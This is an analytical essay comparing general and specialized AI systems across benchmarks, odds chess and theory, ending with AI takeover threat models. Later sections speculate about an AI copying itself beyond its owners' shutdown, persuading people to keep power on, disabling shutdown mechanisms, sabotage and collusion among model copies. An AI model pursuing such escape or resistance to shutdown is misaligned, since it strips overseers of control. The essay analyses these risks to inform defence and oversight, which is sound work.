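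Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the goal of artificial general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence," a system that could learn to outdo humans at anything they can do and learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. Such a system would be extremely general. Their real objection is to using one finished model for everything. That objection is compatible with a general learner that produces specialists, much as human children grow up to be seal hunters or mammoth hunters.

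### What a generalist can match in principle

By contrast, *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) gives a condition under which a generalist matches every specialist. The generalist is a language model that learns from an equal mixture of tasks, and its *excess loss* on a task is how much worse its predictions are than the best possible ones. Dalla Riva proved that if the model has zero excess loss on the mixture, it has zero excess loss on each task. The intuition is that excess loss can't be negative, so its average is zero only if it is zero on every task.

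A specialist isn't guaranteed to do as well on tasks other than its own. A finch that only cracks seeds can treat all insects alike without getting worse at cracking seeds. But on a task that requires telling stinging insects from harmless ones, it must do worse than a bird that distinguishes them.

The theorem depends on the generalist having enough capacity to represent every distinction that any of its tasks requires. Without that capacity, zero excess loss is impossible and the guarantee doesn't apply. Even with it, real training may never reach zero excess loss. A model can also store a distinction and still fail to use it when it answers. A low average excess guarantees little about any one task, since an average of 0.01 over a hundred tasks could mean an excess of 1 on a single task and zero on the rest. Dalla Riva tested the theory on very small language models with texts such as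 *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in several languages, not on commercial systems.

Stiles and Wornell (2026), in *Optimal Multitask Representations Under a Rate Constraint*, worked out what happens when capacity is limited. In their model, a system must compress each input to a fixed number of bits before it knows which task it will face. Spending *r* bits on one feature of the input leaves

2^(−2*r*)

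of the original uncertainty about it. Suppose the input has 16 features. A specialist divides its bits among the 4 it considers most useful, and a generalist divides them among all 16.

| Budget | Uncertainty left, specialist's 4 features | Uncertainty left, other 12 features |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, specialist | 6% | 100% |
| 8 bits, generalist | 50% | 50% |
| 64 bits, specialist | almost 0% | 100% |
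| 64 bits, generalist | 0.4% | 0.4% |

With 8 bits, the specialist represents the most useful features far more accurately. With 64 bits, both represent them accurately enough for most purposes, but the specialist still has no information about the other features. Stiles and Wornell proved that the specialist performs better when the bit budget is small enough and the generalist performs better when it is large enough. This holds if the specialist's features are more useful than average for the tasks that matter and those tasks also depend on something it leaves out. Experiments with photographs of faces showed similar changes in the ranking as the budget grew.

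Compromising between tasks can also hurt performance. Stiles and Wornell give an example with a common task that needs moderate precision and a rare task that needs very high precision. The common task should get priority when bits are scarce, and the rare one when they are plentiful. In one version, any fixed training target from the standard class they studied has more than 5.67 times the lowest possible loss at one of two bit budgets. But when no task needs very fine precision, a target based on the average of all the tasks does nearly as well as possible at every budget. In one such case, its loss is at most 16% above the minimum.

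The budget here is the amount of information a system keeps about each input, not its size or training cost. The result still gives reason to expect that specialized systems will do best in other settings when capacity is limited, and that more capacity will favor general systems.

### Finance, medicine and mathematics

In early language models, breadth and capacity grew together. In March 2023, Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained on a roughly equal mix of financial and general text. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much broader model, the same month. Li, Chan and colleagues compared the two in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023). On questions that required several steps of reasoning about financial reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT about 43%.

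A general model also outperformed a specialized one on medical questions. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine, correctly answered 86.5% of a standard set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 90.2% with no additional medical training, though it used an elaborate prompting method that included showing the model similar solved questions and combining several answers.

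GPT-4 probably had a far larger training budget than BloombergGPT, so neither result shows that breadth itself was an advantage. But both show that owning a specialized collection of text wasn't enough to stay ahead of a stronger general model.

In mathematics, specialized systems were ahead for about a year. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points out of 42, the level of a silver medal. AlphaProof was trained on a very large number of problems in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. People had to translate the contest problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 a version of Google's general Gemini model scored 35 points, the level of a gold medal, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. Google had given this version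 extra training on theorem-proving and a collection of good solutions to learn from, so it was not purely a generalist.

Other general models have since become strong at olympiad-level problems. On a set of 400 such problems with short answers, *Intern-S1-Pro* reports a score of 86.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Developers now devote a large part of general models' training to mathematics and code, so this progress is best described as general models acquiring a specialized skill.

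### A contest programmer and its successor

The most detailed comparison comes from OpenAI, which tested its own general and specialized models. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) begins with o1, a general model trained through reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for correct answers) to reason at length before responding. OpenAI then built a specialist, o1-ioi, to compete in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students.

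To specialize o1 for the contest, OpenAI trained it further with an emphasis on hard programming problems, and OpenAI's engineers designed a contest strategy. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem and ran them on 256 test inputs that it had also written. It grouped programs that gave the same outputs, scored the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, beginning with the hardest parts.

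OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a successor trained with much more reinforcement learning and no hand-designed contest strategy. The systems also competed in simulated contests on Codeforces, a website that gives programmers chess-style ratings.

| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 points (of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | not reported |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | not reported |
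| o1-ioi with full strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 396 |

Specialization raised the rating by 541 points, which means o1-ioi should finish ahead of o1 in about 96% of contests. Three-quarters of the gain came from the hand-designed strategy and the rest from the extra training. At the IOI, the strategy scored 213 points, while choosing programs at random would have scored 156.

Then o3 gained another 510 rating points, enough to finish ahead of the specialist about 95% of the time. It passed the gold-medal threshold of about 360 points under the normal limit of 50 submissions, while o1-ioi reached 362 only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem. OpenAI also used a very simple selection method for o3. It drew about 1,000 programs per problem, instead of the 10,000 it drew for each part with o1-ioi, and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation.

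On some problems, o3, the general model, checked its work by writing a slow but simple program and comparing that program's answers with those of its fast program. Engineers had built a version of this testing into the specialist, but o3 learned to do it on its own.

This comparison can't show whether o3 did better than o1-ioi because it was more general or because it was trained more. OpenAI trained o3 more than o1-ioi, and the version tested on the IOI problems was also trained on newer data. Programming was a major part of that training. The comparison does show that a specialized system can quickly lose its lead when the underlying general models are improving fast.

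Contest-specific methods can still help a weaker model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach with gpt-oss-120b, a general model whose weights anyone can download. Their method generates many programs, groups them by behavior, ranks the groups and submits from each in turn. It reached the gold-medal level at the 2025 IOI, the first time an open-weight model had done so. Specialized methods seem to partly substitute for general capability, so they are most valuable to those without the strongest model.

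### Two models, one set of biology data

One reason to expect specialized models to outperform general ones is that they have better data about their field. Shanghai AI Laboratory removed most of that difference when it compared Intern-S1-Pro, a trillion-parameter model for general and scientific work, with a model trained only on the Biology-Instruction data set. Both models learned from the same biological information, although the laboratory reworded it for Intern-S1-Pro.

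The broader model scored higher than the biology model on 17 of 21 tasks, and its average was 52.45 against 39.24. Part of that gap comes from one task, predicting how brightly a protein glows, where the broader model scored 78.14 and the biology model 2.57. Across the other 20 tasks, the broader model still leads by about 10 points on average. The biology model has a large lead on a few tasks, such as sorting certain RNA molecules into families, where it scored 63.09 against 34.50.

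The laboratory credits both its model's larger size and its stronger general reasoning, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects. A fair test of breadth would require training a second trillion-parameter model on biology alone, which would be very expensive. The biology model's score of 2.57 is also low enough to suggest that it failed to learn the task at all, so the size of the gap between the two models shows little about the value of generality.

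General models without this biology training did much worse on the same test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 10.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 12.0, far below even the narrow biology model, which scored below Intern-S1-Pro, a general model trained on biology. Yet GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both did better than Intern-S1-Pro on mathematics and programming. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 100 on a mathematics contest where Intern-S1-Pro scored 93.1. Newer models may do better at biology, but on this test general ability made specialized training more productive and didn't replace it.

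Intern-S1-Pro also has a specialized module that processes long series of measurements, such as brain waves or earthquake signals, before the language model receives them. On one biological task with such data, *Intern-S1-Pro* reports a score of 88.3, compared with 17.9 for the best of the general models, which lacked the module. Those general models were mostly smaller and cheaper versions of commercial models, so the gap may overstate the module's contribution.

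### Chess and protein structure

Chess is the clearest case of a specialized system beating general ones. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that it is no longer difficult to write a program that plays much better than Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player of recent times. General language models took much longer to become even decent players. In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned site for AI competitions, held a chess tournament for them, and even the winner, OpenAI's o3, played like an amateur. General models have improved greatly since then, so that result doesn't show how well they play now. But a chess engine examines millions of positions a second, and a language model that reasons in words would have to beat it while examining only a tiny fraction as many.

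The chess engine has an advantage because the rules never change, a computer can represent the position exactly, and everyone agrees on who won. Developers can therefore build in all the assumptions the engine will ever need.

Protein structure prediction has some of the same features. AlphaFold had a clear target, the position of each atom, and a large public collection of known structures to learn from. The biology test results aren't evidence against its lead, since those tasks involve properties such as a protein's stability or brightness rather than its three-dimensional shape.

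### A market with a generalist in it

In the comparisons so far, one model does the whole task. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) lets narrow and broad agents compete for individual steps by bidding. The highest bidder takes the next step, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and keeps any reward that follows. An agent therefore earns money if it leaves the problem in a state that others will pay to take over. All agents also pay rent. Those that go bankrupt disappear, and the richest produce slightly altered copies of themselves.

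In one experiment, AI agents answered questions about companies' financial filings. Each specialist could use only one of four tools. The researchers then added a generalist with access to all four to test whether it would displace the specialists. The number of generalists rose briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then fell back to one. The specialists that searched the official filings database and those that searched the web grew to roughly five to eight agents each.

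Qi and colleagues attribute this to changes in the agents' instructions. A specialist's instructions became more precise about when to act and what evidence to accept, while the generalist's filled up with broad and not very precise advice for many situations. This is negative transfer, because several tasks were competing for room in one set of instructions.

Every agent in the experiment ran on the same frozen language model, and only their instructions and tools differed. The "specialists" were generalists with narrow jobs. The result supports dividing up work, but it provides little evidence about whether narrow models beat broad ones.

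The evidence is mixed on whether the market as a whole beats one agent with full access. On the financial questions, the market averaged 52.5% over several runs, and the single agent scored 45%. On a set of mathematics problems, a single agent scored 51.9%, while the market averaged only 43.9%, with a best run of 57.0%.

Another of their tests does include a traditional specialist. The task was to arrange a neural network's calculations on a chip to use little energy and time, and lower scores are better. DOSA, a method engineers designed for this problem, scored 80.2. A single agent based on Google's general Gemma model scored 43.1, and the market of agents scored 39.3. Most of the improvement over DOSA therefore came from using a general model, and dividing the work among agents added a little more.

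### Generalists that use and build specialists

A generalist doesn't have to outperform a specialist that it can use as a tool. A language model with access to a chess engine can play at the engine's level by querying it for each move. The generalist needs to recognize when a tool applies, give it the right problem and interpret the result.

Suppose a specialist gets 95% of the problems in its field right and a generalist gets 60%. If the generalist hands over nine in ten of those problems and attempts the rest itself, it gets

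0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

of them right, and it can still do everything else. This sort of delegation pays only if the specialist really is much better. The commercial routers that sent questions to one of several language models gained little from it, because those models were mostly good at the same things.

A general AI system can also build a specialized one. If a chess program that beats Carlsen is fairly easy to write, then a general model that writes software well can produce one, even if it plays badly itself. Similarly, a general agent can collect data on a narrow problem, train a small model on that data, and then use the small model at much lower cost.

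*Model of Models* (2026) describes a system that does this in a single step. It receives a few examples of a task and produces a small neural network for that task alone. In one test, each task was to predict points on a particular wave defined by two hidden numbers. The resulting network's average squared error was 1.84 after one example, 0.06 after three and 0.0003 after ten. The broad system had learned how waves work in general, so it needed only a few examples to build an accurate network for one of them.

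The test also shows how badly a specialist can do on the wrong task. When the researchers used a network built for one wave to predict another, its error rose to 5.96, higher than the 4.14 from always guessing the average value. The network had no way to detect the mistake, and the general system that had built it was responsible for matching it to the right problem.

Waves of this kind are among the simplest families of tasks. The specialist for protein structure, by contrast, took a large team years to build and depended on decades of laboratory measurements. A generalist facing a problem of that size has to find an existing specialist or gather the data for a new one, and both require time and access. Without its tools, the generalist can do the task only as well as its own training allows.

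## General AI against narrow systems and people

Nobody has run a full-scale contest between a general AI and people with narrow AI systems, so predictions rely on evidence from animals, results from games, and arguments about what intelligence can achieve with few resources.

### What carries over from animals

Flexible behavior helps animals most in unfamiliar conditions. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), illustrates the same advantage with two people who move to a new town. Alice memorizes the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth will do better on any other trip. A narrow AI system has Alice's disadvantage when it operates outside its training conditions.

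Generality's advantage may be brief among machines, because developers can retrain a narrow system far faster than finches can evolve new bills. The training method can also be general, even when the programs it produces are not. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, couldn't play checkers. But a variant of the algorithm behind AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, broke records at chess and did very well at Atari games. Each program trained this way was still narrow, so people with a general training method could make a new specialist for each new game.

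The number of founders matters for introduced animals partly because small groups suffer from inbreeding and a shortage of mates. Software has neither problem, but more copies can still raise the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose each copy of an AI has a 5% chance of setting itself up where its owners can't shut it down. If the copies succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of fifty succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. But the copies all have the same weights, so a defense that stops one may stop them all. If the copies always succeed or fail together, the chance that any of the fifty succeeds is still 5%.

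Large-brained mammals are at risk today partly because they breed slowly. AI does not have this disadvantage, because a model that was expensive to train can be copied, and every copy benefits from the training. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) adds that machines can pool what they learn, as self-driving cars do. A fleet of *N* cars gathers experience *N* times as fast as one car, and each car bears only 1/*N* of the shared costs. In a contest with AI, people would have the same disadvantage as large-brained mammals, since raising and training a human expert takes decades.

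Models still need computing power to run, much as animals need food. If a general model needs a hundred times as much computing power as a narrow one, the chips that run 1,000 copies of the general model could run 100,000 copies of the narrow one. There is still a trade-off between intelligence and numbers, but it is much looser than in animals, because a bird has to feed its brain even when life is easy, while a model that nobody is using needs little more than storage.

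In birds, innovation reduced the risk from habitat loss but gave no detectable protection against hunting or invasive species. Slow breeding may explain part of that difference. Software doesn't breed slowly, but it does depend on physical conditions, as a mammal depends on its forest. An AI can't respond to a power cut after it has happened. It would have to act earlier, by placing copies elsewhere or persuading people to leave the power on. Flexibility would therefore help an AI mainly against threats that it can foresee and influence.

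Even where a mechanism carries over from animals to AI, the size of its effect may differ. The animal studies mostly compare modest differences in relative brain size, so they can't show what happens when one side thinks thousands of times faster than the other.

The species in these studies also rarely fight each other. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* looks for other cases of smarter animals dominating less intelligent ones and finds no pattern. Leopards, for example, sometimes kill the chimpanzees that share their forests. The post concludes that humans probably crossed some threshold that other clever animals didn't, and that nobody knows whether there is another threshold above us.

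A comment on the post uses the Hawk-Dove game to give one reason why animals often avoid fighting to the finish. In the game, two animals compete for something worth *V*. Hawks fight, and the loser of a fight between two hawks suffers an injury that does *C* worth of harm. Doves back down. When *C* is greater than *V*, hawks stop spreading once they make up a share *V*/*C* of the population. If *V* is 2 and *C* is 10, only a fifth of the animals will be hawks.

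The comment also describes Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly commits to going straight can beat a more intelligent one, whose best response is to swerve. People might use the same tactic by installing a simple automatic shutdown that no argument can stop, though the tactic would work only if the AI couldn't disable the shutdown.

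### Chess with a missing piece

Chess gives some idea of how far skill can make up for a lack of resources. Strong players have long given weaker ones *odds* by starting a game without one of their own pieces. Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, a free chess engine, to play this way against people online. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that a specially trained network, playing without a knight, beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match with 14 wins, 2 losses and 2 draws.

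The engine has since done well with larger handicaps. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds engines on home computers, describes offering $300 to the first strong titled player to outscore the engine over 30 games. The engine started without its queen and the human without one knight. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, won the prize.

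These are some of the results, with the human's thinking time:

| Missing from the engine's side | Opponent | Time for the game + each move | Engine's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen (human lacks a knight) | Jeffery Xiong | 3 min + 1 s | lost 14–20 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | grandmasters in the world's top 50 | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
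| Rook | players with an average rating of 2166 | 90 min + 30 s | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |

Kaufman reports Nakamura's result in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Nakamura had earlier lost a fast match at knight odds by 14 to 2, and he expected the engine's larger handicap to help him more than it did.

The other two rook results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), and they show how much thinking time matters. Chess ratings are designed so that a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

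1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Without a rook, the engine performed like a player rated 2909 in the fast games but only 2321 in the slow ones. Against an opponent rated 2700, that implies a score of about 77% in fast games and 10% in slow ones. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the players in the slow games were much weaker than 2700. The engine also did better against the stronger players there, and using only those games raises the figure to about 16%.

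Over 60 moves, people had 120 minutes in the slow games and 5 in the fast ones. The engine moved quickly in both, so the extra time helped only the people. Having 24 times as long to think made them likely to win games they would probably have lost at the faster pace.

Slow games are still hard for the human. In Jerusalem, nobody beat the engine at rook odds with an accuracy score below 97%, as measured by another engine, and some players lost with scores of 90–92%. The engine kept positions complicated until the human had made enough errors to lose the advantage of the extra rook. Kaufman estimates that an even match in slow games needs a human rated about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds, both well below the ratings of the world's top players.

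Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes Kaufman's report that Benjamin, a former US champion, led the chess engine Leela 4 to 3 with one game left in a slow match at knight odds. Benjamin was rated 2473 at the time, so an estimate of 2600 for Leela at these odds may be slightly too high, though eight games are too few to tell.

These handicaps are also small compared with the ones in most AI takeover scenarios. By the usual count (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen), each side starts with 39 points, excluding the king. An engine without its queen still has 77% of its material, and one without a rook has 87%. These values are crude, and Kaufman argues that they don't suit the opening position. But a new AI with a thousandth of its opponents' money, machines and allies would have a far larger handicap than an engine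 without a rook. Money and machines can also multiply, unlike chess pieces.

The odds engines usually beat people in fast games despite starting a piece down. This is excellent evidence that people are far from the limit of skill, but poor evidence that general intelligence confers an advantage, because the engines were the specialists and their human opponents had far more general intelligence.

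The engine even has to specialize in beating fallible opponents. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that with the usual search method, letting the engine examine more positions improved its odds play only up to a point, after which it began to play like the strongest ordinary engines, which are worse at odds chess. A likely reason is that an ordinary engine searches for the best moves against perfect replies, and a side missing a queen has no good moves against them. A new search method that addressed this raised the odds engines' ratings against people by about 150 points.

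### How much generality does a winner need?

If a specialist can beat people at chess, perhaps a specialist in persuasion or weapons design could beat them at something more important. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post from 2014, makes this case with a simple model. It gives each AI scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and multiplies them to get its power. Suppose that these three designs are equally hard to build:

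| Social, spatial and scientific scores | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

The most powerful design is the most specialized one that still scores above 0 in every column, because a 0 in any column would make its power 0. The post concludes that the most dangerous AI might have only the bare minimum of general intelligence and an overwhelming advantage in one narrow skill.

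The conclusion depends on the assumption that the three designs are equally hard to build. The post defends this assumption by suggesting that improving one ability might disrupt another. Because the abilities are multiplied, raising either of the specialist's 5s to 10 would double its power, as much as raising its 100 to 200, so developers would have a strong reason to make it more general unless that were unusually difficult. Current AI development gives little sign that it is, since general models have acquired many specialized skills.

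One commenter objects that a person using a purely narrow tool supplies the abilities it lacks. In the same model, a person who scores 10 on everything has a power of 1,000, and a general AI that scores 20 on everything has a power of 8,000. A narrow tool with a social score of 100 raises the person's power to 100 × 10 × 10, or 10,000, more than the AI's. If the AI gets the same tool, its power rises to 40,000. These numbers are arbitrary, but in this model the winner depends on who has access to the tool.

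Another comment says that a narrow intelligence can try only one approach, while a general one can search through many. Suppose a specialist has one plan with a 50% chance of working, and a generalist has eight plans that each have a 15% chance. If the generalist can try all eight, and they succeed or fail independently, its chance of success is 1 − 0.85⁸, or about 73%. If the first failure alerts everyone and ends the contest, its chance is 15%. Breadth therefore helps much more when a contestant can fail and try again.

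A third commenter asks why evolution hasn't filled every niche with specialized intelligences if they are so effective. Humans became chemical engineers before evolution produced an animal with that ability from birth. The post's author replies that a little understanding and planning may be very useful, and that people took a long time to become as powerful as they are now. This matches the evidence about human culture, but it leaves open how much an AI would gain from having more general intelligence than people.

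### Can people keep up?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that general intelligence would give an AI an enormous advantage, and that an AI with enough of it would win. People can fly faster than a falcon and dive deeper than a whale, although they evolved for neither, because they can learn about almost anything and build the machines they need. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest judging a mind's generality by how much it can learn rather than how much it already knows. They admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality.

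Many people wrongly think skilled humans are close to the top of the range of mental ability, according to a comment on *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president. The comment cites technology in general as evidence, since specialized machines nearly always outperform unaided people. Odds chess supports this point well. But if most examples of superhuman ability are narrow machines, those examples are equally good evidence for what people could do with such machines.

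Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people couldn't keep up with AI even if they enhanced themselves. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* compares enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to race the Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a race car may be possible, but engineers would build the race car long before. Even a person who could control ten computers by thought couldn't keep up with an AI that controlled a million and worked ten thousand times faster.

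Comparing AI's abilities with people's makes sense if the two compete, but people can also use AI as a tool. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) take roughly this view, calling AI a "normal technology," like electricity or the internet, which people can and should keep under control. They also distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world. They argue that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who have AI to help them.

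On that view, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They expect the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. Both tasks are good tests of the view because they depend on events or people that nobody can predict perfectly, so extra intelligence might soon stop helping. Chess has much more room for improvement because every position has a best move that a better player could find.

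A person who uses a tool may contribute very little. Someone who overrules a chess engine usually picks a worse move. If AI systems become that much better than people at business or war, a company or army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. People would then remain in control only if they accepted the losses or if all sides agreed to wait for human approval.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues against building systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence, because he considers that combination the most dangerous. He would still allow narrow systems, even very powerful ones, general systems at human level, and passive "oracles" that answer questions but don't act. He also recommends combining AI with ordinary software in ways that people can monitor and understand.

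Aguirre's advice assumes that a general autonomous AI could defeat people with narrow tools. If it couldn't, people would have much less reason to avoid building one. The three properties are also hard to keep apart. An oracle becomes an agent if someone writes a short program that prompts it for the next action and carries out the answer. Narrow tools could also be dangerous without autonomy, since a person could use one to design a virus.

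### Many services against one agent

Drexler expects AI research to produce a growing collection of services, each with a limited job, including some that create new services. Together they could do anything that a single general agent could do. By the time someone builds a dangerous superintelligent agent, he expects people to have better tools than today's, which could include superhuman help with defense.

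Drexler distinguishes *supercapabilities*, which are enormous by present standards, from what Bostrom calls *superpowers*, which are abilities far beyond those of the rest of the world combined. A superpower, like a decisive advantage, depends on what rivals have. An AI that could design a new weapon in a day would terrify people today, but it might not if security systems had already studied ten thousand such weapons.

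Preparing for an attack would begin with teams of AI systems competing to design attacks and defenses in simulations that deliberately favored the attackers. People would then deploy the defenses with much more equipment than seemed necessary, monitor who had the physical means for an attack, and intervene when needed. Drexler notes that some operating systems already have mathematical proofs of certain security properties. No amount of intelligence can invalidate a correct proof, but an attacker could still deceive the operator or exploit something the proof doesn't cover.

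The plan requires the defenders to have enough time before the agent appears. Drexler acknowledges that automated AI research could open a wide gap between the leading developer and everyone else. He also warns that the services in his model could help someone build a dangerous agent, give criminals new abilities, or begin to act together like an agent that nobody designed.

Drexler argued that it would be hard to fit so many abilities into a single system. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he wrote that language models had "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened this argument, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He still saw no persuasive reason to prefer one powerful agent to a group of systems with separate jobs. The same general model can do many of those jobs with some extra training or different instructions.

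A contest between one general AI and many narrow ones is less likely than Drexler's original report suggested, because the defenders would probably be using general models too, perhaps copies of the attacker. Their advantage would then come more from numbers, preparation and separate roles than from specialized skill.

### One contest, with fixed and changing rules

Suppose a general AI plays one game of chess a day against a team of people. The people use a chess engine rated 3500, and the AI plays at 2500 without help. Under the rating formula, the AI can expect to score about 0.3%. Its ability to write poetry or diagnose diseases makes no difference. If it writes its own engine, rated 3400, its expected score rises to 36%, and if it gets a copy of the people's engine, to 50%. In a fixed game, generality helps the AI only if it lets the AI become or obtain a good enough specialist.

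Now suppose that the game changes from time to time. Sometimes the board gets an extra row, and sometimes the new game isn't chess at all. After each change, the people need *T* days to adapt their narrow system, while the AI adapts almost immediately. The people win 10% of the games before their system is ready and 90% afterward. If the game changes every *L* days, and *L* is at least *T*, the people's share of wins is

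0.9 − 0.8 × *T* / *L*

With *T* at 30 days, people win about 83% of the games if the rules change once a year, 50% if they change every 60 days, and 10% if they change every 30 days. Their narrow system is equally good in each case, but it loses its value when the rules change about as fast as people can rebuild it. This is the novelty claim applied to a contest. People could protect themselves by adapting faster or by slowing the changes.

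In most real contests, the players can also change the contest itself. The AI might rent more computers, hire a better engineer, sabotage the people's chess engine or persuade the organizer to switch games every morning. The people might ban computers, refuse to play or turn the AI off. Generality is most useful here, because a chess engine can't do any of these things. But the AI also has to be in a position to do them. If the people choose the game, run the computers and hold the prize money, they can keep the money even if the AI wins every game.

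Kaufman's $300 challenge is a small example of how rules can affect results. At first, most games gave the human three minutes with no extra time per move, and the engine scored over 86% against strong players. Kaufman then allowed one extra second per move, a change the engine could not influence. Wins against the engine took more than 70 moves on average, so this added over a minute to the original three. The engine's performance fell by more than 100 rating points, although the players' practice probably contributed to the drop.

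### Speed, resources, coordination and access

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires the AI's speed to matter outside a computer. Suppose an AI thinks 10,000 times faster than people, but waiting for things like deliveries, experiments or permits takes up 10% of the time people need for a project. The AI would finish only about ten times faster, even if its thinking were instant. That could still be enough to win, since it would cut a 30-day delay in the chess contest to 3 days. People who expect to keep control have to assume that such waits are long and hard to avoid. The AI's advantage will be greatest in work done almost entirely on computers, such as hacking or software design.

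An AI that starts with few resources has to grow before anyone stops it. If it has a thousandth of its rivals' resources and grows by 50% a year while they grow by 5%, it will take about 19 years to catch up. If its resources triple every year instead, it will take about six and a half. Either is a long time to avoid interference. To take over, a small newcomer therefore needs much faster growth, a way to take control of other people's resources, or a plan in which total resources don't matter much. An AI that already runs a large share of the economy would need none of these.

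*Coordination* could favor either side. Drexler expects people to have AI systems check each other, and argues that secret cooperation between different systems is fragile. If each of ten systems has an independent 20% chance of reporting a plot, the chance that none reports it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If all ten are copies of one model and always make the same decision, the chance is 80%. Identical copies are more exposed to a single good defense, but they may act as a unit more easily. People must also coordinate, since a shutdown works only if everyone who runs a copy takes part.

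According to Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares haven't settled whether a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with ours, would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* points to an assumption that their book barely defends, that nobody can soon build a superintelligent AI without giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. If that assumption is wrong, people could have superhuman help without creating a superhuman opponent, as Drexler and Aguirre hope.

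*Access* may be the easiest of the four for people to control, because an AI can use only the computers, money and machines it can reach. But people tend to give useful systems more access. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, contrasts two ways AI has entered medicine. A specialized tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, needs a hospital's approval, a large budget and staff training, whereas a doctor can use a general chatbot with just a phone. In one study, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. They still made those decisions themselves, which is far from handing over control, but the chatbot began to influence how doctors treat patients without any hospital having to approve it.
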